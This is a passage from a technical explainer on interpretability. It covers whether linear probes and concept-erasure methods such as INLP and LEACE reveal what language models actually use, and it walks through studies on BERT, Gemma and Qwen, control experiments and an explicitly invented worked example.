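A probe identified the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure hurt the predictions.

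For the last column, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property can account for the loss. Accuracy didn't fully return for grammatical role, so INLP had probably removed other information too. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much as INLP did, which is further evidence of this.

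Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a similar question about a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

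Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Most of the features aligned with the probe therefore had little influence on the answers. The 1% is a lenient baseline, because many random features are probably inactive on any given statement.

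The model's output can also stay the same after a successful erasure. In one run in *Refit the Probe*, a small model had learned to track whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the model still solved the task. The information may have remained in a nonlinear form. This was the only run of its kind, and in most of the others erasure did far more damage than removing random directions.

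### The emotion-vector study

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, from November 2026, shows how much the choice of random control can matter. The paper identifies directions for eight emotions, such as joy and fear, in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Together the directions span seven dimensions. A probe that used only a tweet's eight emotion scores classified its sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, close to the 91.7% and 93.5% achieved by probes on the full activations.

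They then removed the emotion directions at one layer while each model judged tweets as positive or negative, and compared the results with the removal of 50 random seven-dimensional subspaces:

| | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Points lost, emotion directions | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Points lost, random directions | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of squared length changed, emotion directions | 4.7% | 8.1% |
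| Share of squared length changed, random directions | 0.8% | 0.35% |
| Extra points lost to emotion removal at matched size | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The emotion directions seem much less important once we account for the size of the edits. Removing them changed the activations about 6 times as much as random removal in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger one. In the last row, only part of the emotion component was removed from each tweet, so that the change was the same size as the random edit. This still caused a slightly larger loss than the random edit.

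Both extra losses were statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, though a stricter interval excluded zero only for the smaller model. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after the same correction.

On tweets, the emotion directions contained 57% to 59% of the squared length of an ordinary sentiment direction, so the damage from removing them could come from losing ordinary sentiment. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the models classify sentiment through a distinctly emotional mechanism. They also don't conclude that the unedited models normally rely on these directions, or that the effect holds across datasets. Their random subspaces were not built from the data, so removing other directions that follow real variation in text might do just as much damage.

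This way of matching edits doesn't work with a refitted probe, which can undo any partial removal. For the sentiment test, the researcher should remove the sentiment direction completely and compare the result with that of completely removing random directions with equal variance.

The shuffled-label control has a weakness in the same models. In the 0.5B model, a single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variation among neutral texts. Class averages based on shuffled labels would differ mostly along that direction, so 50 shuffled erasers would all make nearly the same edit.

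### Does erasure remove the wrong information?

Kumar and colleagues make the main criticism of amnesic probing. In their INLP experiments, described earlier, erasing a concept also removed features correlated with it, which damaged classifiers that had never used the concept. The more strongly the concept and main-task labels were correlated, the faster INLP destroyed performance on the main task.

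One recommended control is to check every eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept being erased. For sentiment, one could train a truth probe on pleasant sentences alone, where sentiment hardly varies, and freeze it. If the probe's AUROC falls after sentiment is erased, the eraser has damaged truth information.

One reply is to use a more precise eraser. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated three of the BERT experiments:

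| BERT's accuracy after removing | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

INLP fails the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. LEACE and mean projection pass for all three. When the researchers restored the labels, accuracy returned to at least 96.6% after LEACE, but for grammatical role it returned to only 87.1% after INLP.

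LEACE avoids unnecessary damage to the activations, but it still removes truth information when truth and sentiment are correlated. Giving the sentiment labels back to the probe doesn't solve this. If sentiment agrees with truth on 90% of sentences, a truth probe can score 90% from those labels alone, whatever the model represents.

Another option is to change sentiment instead of removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that all the leading methods face a tradeoff between removing a concept thoroughly and preserving other information, but that switching a concept to a different value is more reliable than removing it.

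A researcher can also compare the model's answers to texts that differ in sentiment. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built medical posts in which they could change one symptom and measure how much a model's diagnosis changed. They then tested how well other methods could estimate that effect. LEACE had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which compared each post with a similar one that differed in the symptom. LEACE correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect only 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method. They tested LEACE on only one dataset, but the result favours comparing sentences that differ in sentiment over using LEACE when the question is how sentiment affects a model's answers.

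Erasure can also remove too little. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, tried to erase gender bias from BERT's word vectors, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 48.7%. But words with a masculine or feminine association still had neighbours with similar associations. The correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Comparing neighbours requires no training, so it is easy to add to the nonlinear audit.

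### What each outcome leaves open

The table applies when the researcher has used LEACE, measured the target probe on new sentences and confirmed that an ordinary linear probe can no longer predict sentiment. "Within-class leakage" means that a linear probe can still predict sentiment among sentences with the same target label.

| Target accuracy | Data | Leakage | Remaining explanations | Next experiment |
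|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Crossed | None found | The target is readable without the labelled sentiment, or the probe uses a third property, such as how likely the text is | Test new topics, then run the model on erased activations |
| Kept | Crossed | Nonlinear only | As above, with sentiment still present in the spread or clustering of activations | Try a nonlinear eraser |
| Kept | Crossed | Within-class | The target interacts with sentiment, or the topics create the same pattern | Compare the within-class probes' directions, using sets with one topic each |
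| Kept | Correlated | Within-class | Target information survives, or the eraser missed sentiment that helps predict the target | Test on crossed sentences |
| Kept | Correlated | None found | A check has missed something, because surviving target information must leave sentiment within the classes | Repeat the checks with more sentences |
| Lost | Correlated | Any | The correlation, a shared representation, or both | Compare with the loss predicted from the labels, then use crossed data |
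| Lost | Crossed | None found | The two share a direction, the sentiment label covers part of the target, or the edit did general damage | Run the random controls and try a narrower sentiment label |
| Lost | Crossed | Nonlinear or within-class | As above, or the target survives only in nonlinear form | Compare nonlinear target probes before and after erasure |

This example and its numbers are invented. A team has 6,000 sentences about everyday acts, with a correlation of 0.6 between "right" and "pleasant". After the team erases sentiment with LEACE, the accuracy of a refitted moral probe falls from 93% to 75%. Fifty random erasures with matched variance leave accuracy between 92% and 93%, so general damage isn't the cause. The team then shuffles the sentiment labels separately among right acts and wrong acts, which preserves their correlation with rightness. Erasing the shuffled labels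 lowers accuracy to 58%, so the correlation alone could explain the original fall.

Following the table, the team writes 1,000 crossed sets of four sentences. Erasing sentiment now lowers the moral probe's score only from 91% to 86%. Random erasures leave it between 90% and 91%, and erasing tense doesn't lower it, so the five-point loss is real but small. The AUROC of the frozen probe from the first dataset rises from 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that it had been using sentiment.

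The team also finds within-class leakage. A sentiment probe trained on right acts has an AUROC of 0.31 on wrong acts, so sentiment runs in opposite directions in the two classes. The leakage probably came from the choice of acts, because each original set used two different acts, much like the sentences about malaria and smallpox. With new sets that use one act in all four sentences, the AUROC is 0.51 and the moral probe still scores 84% after erasure.

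Finally, the team erases sentiment at every layer and asks the model whether each act is right or wrong. The model's answer changes for 6% of sentences, compared with 1% to 2% after random erasures, so the model uses something that the eraser removed. To find out what, the team rewrites each sentence in a cheerful and a gloomy tone without changing the act. If the answers rarely differ between the two versions, the eraser probably removed information about harm as well as tone.
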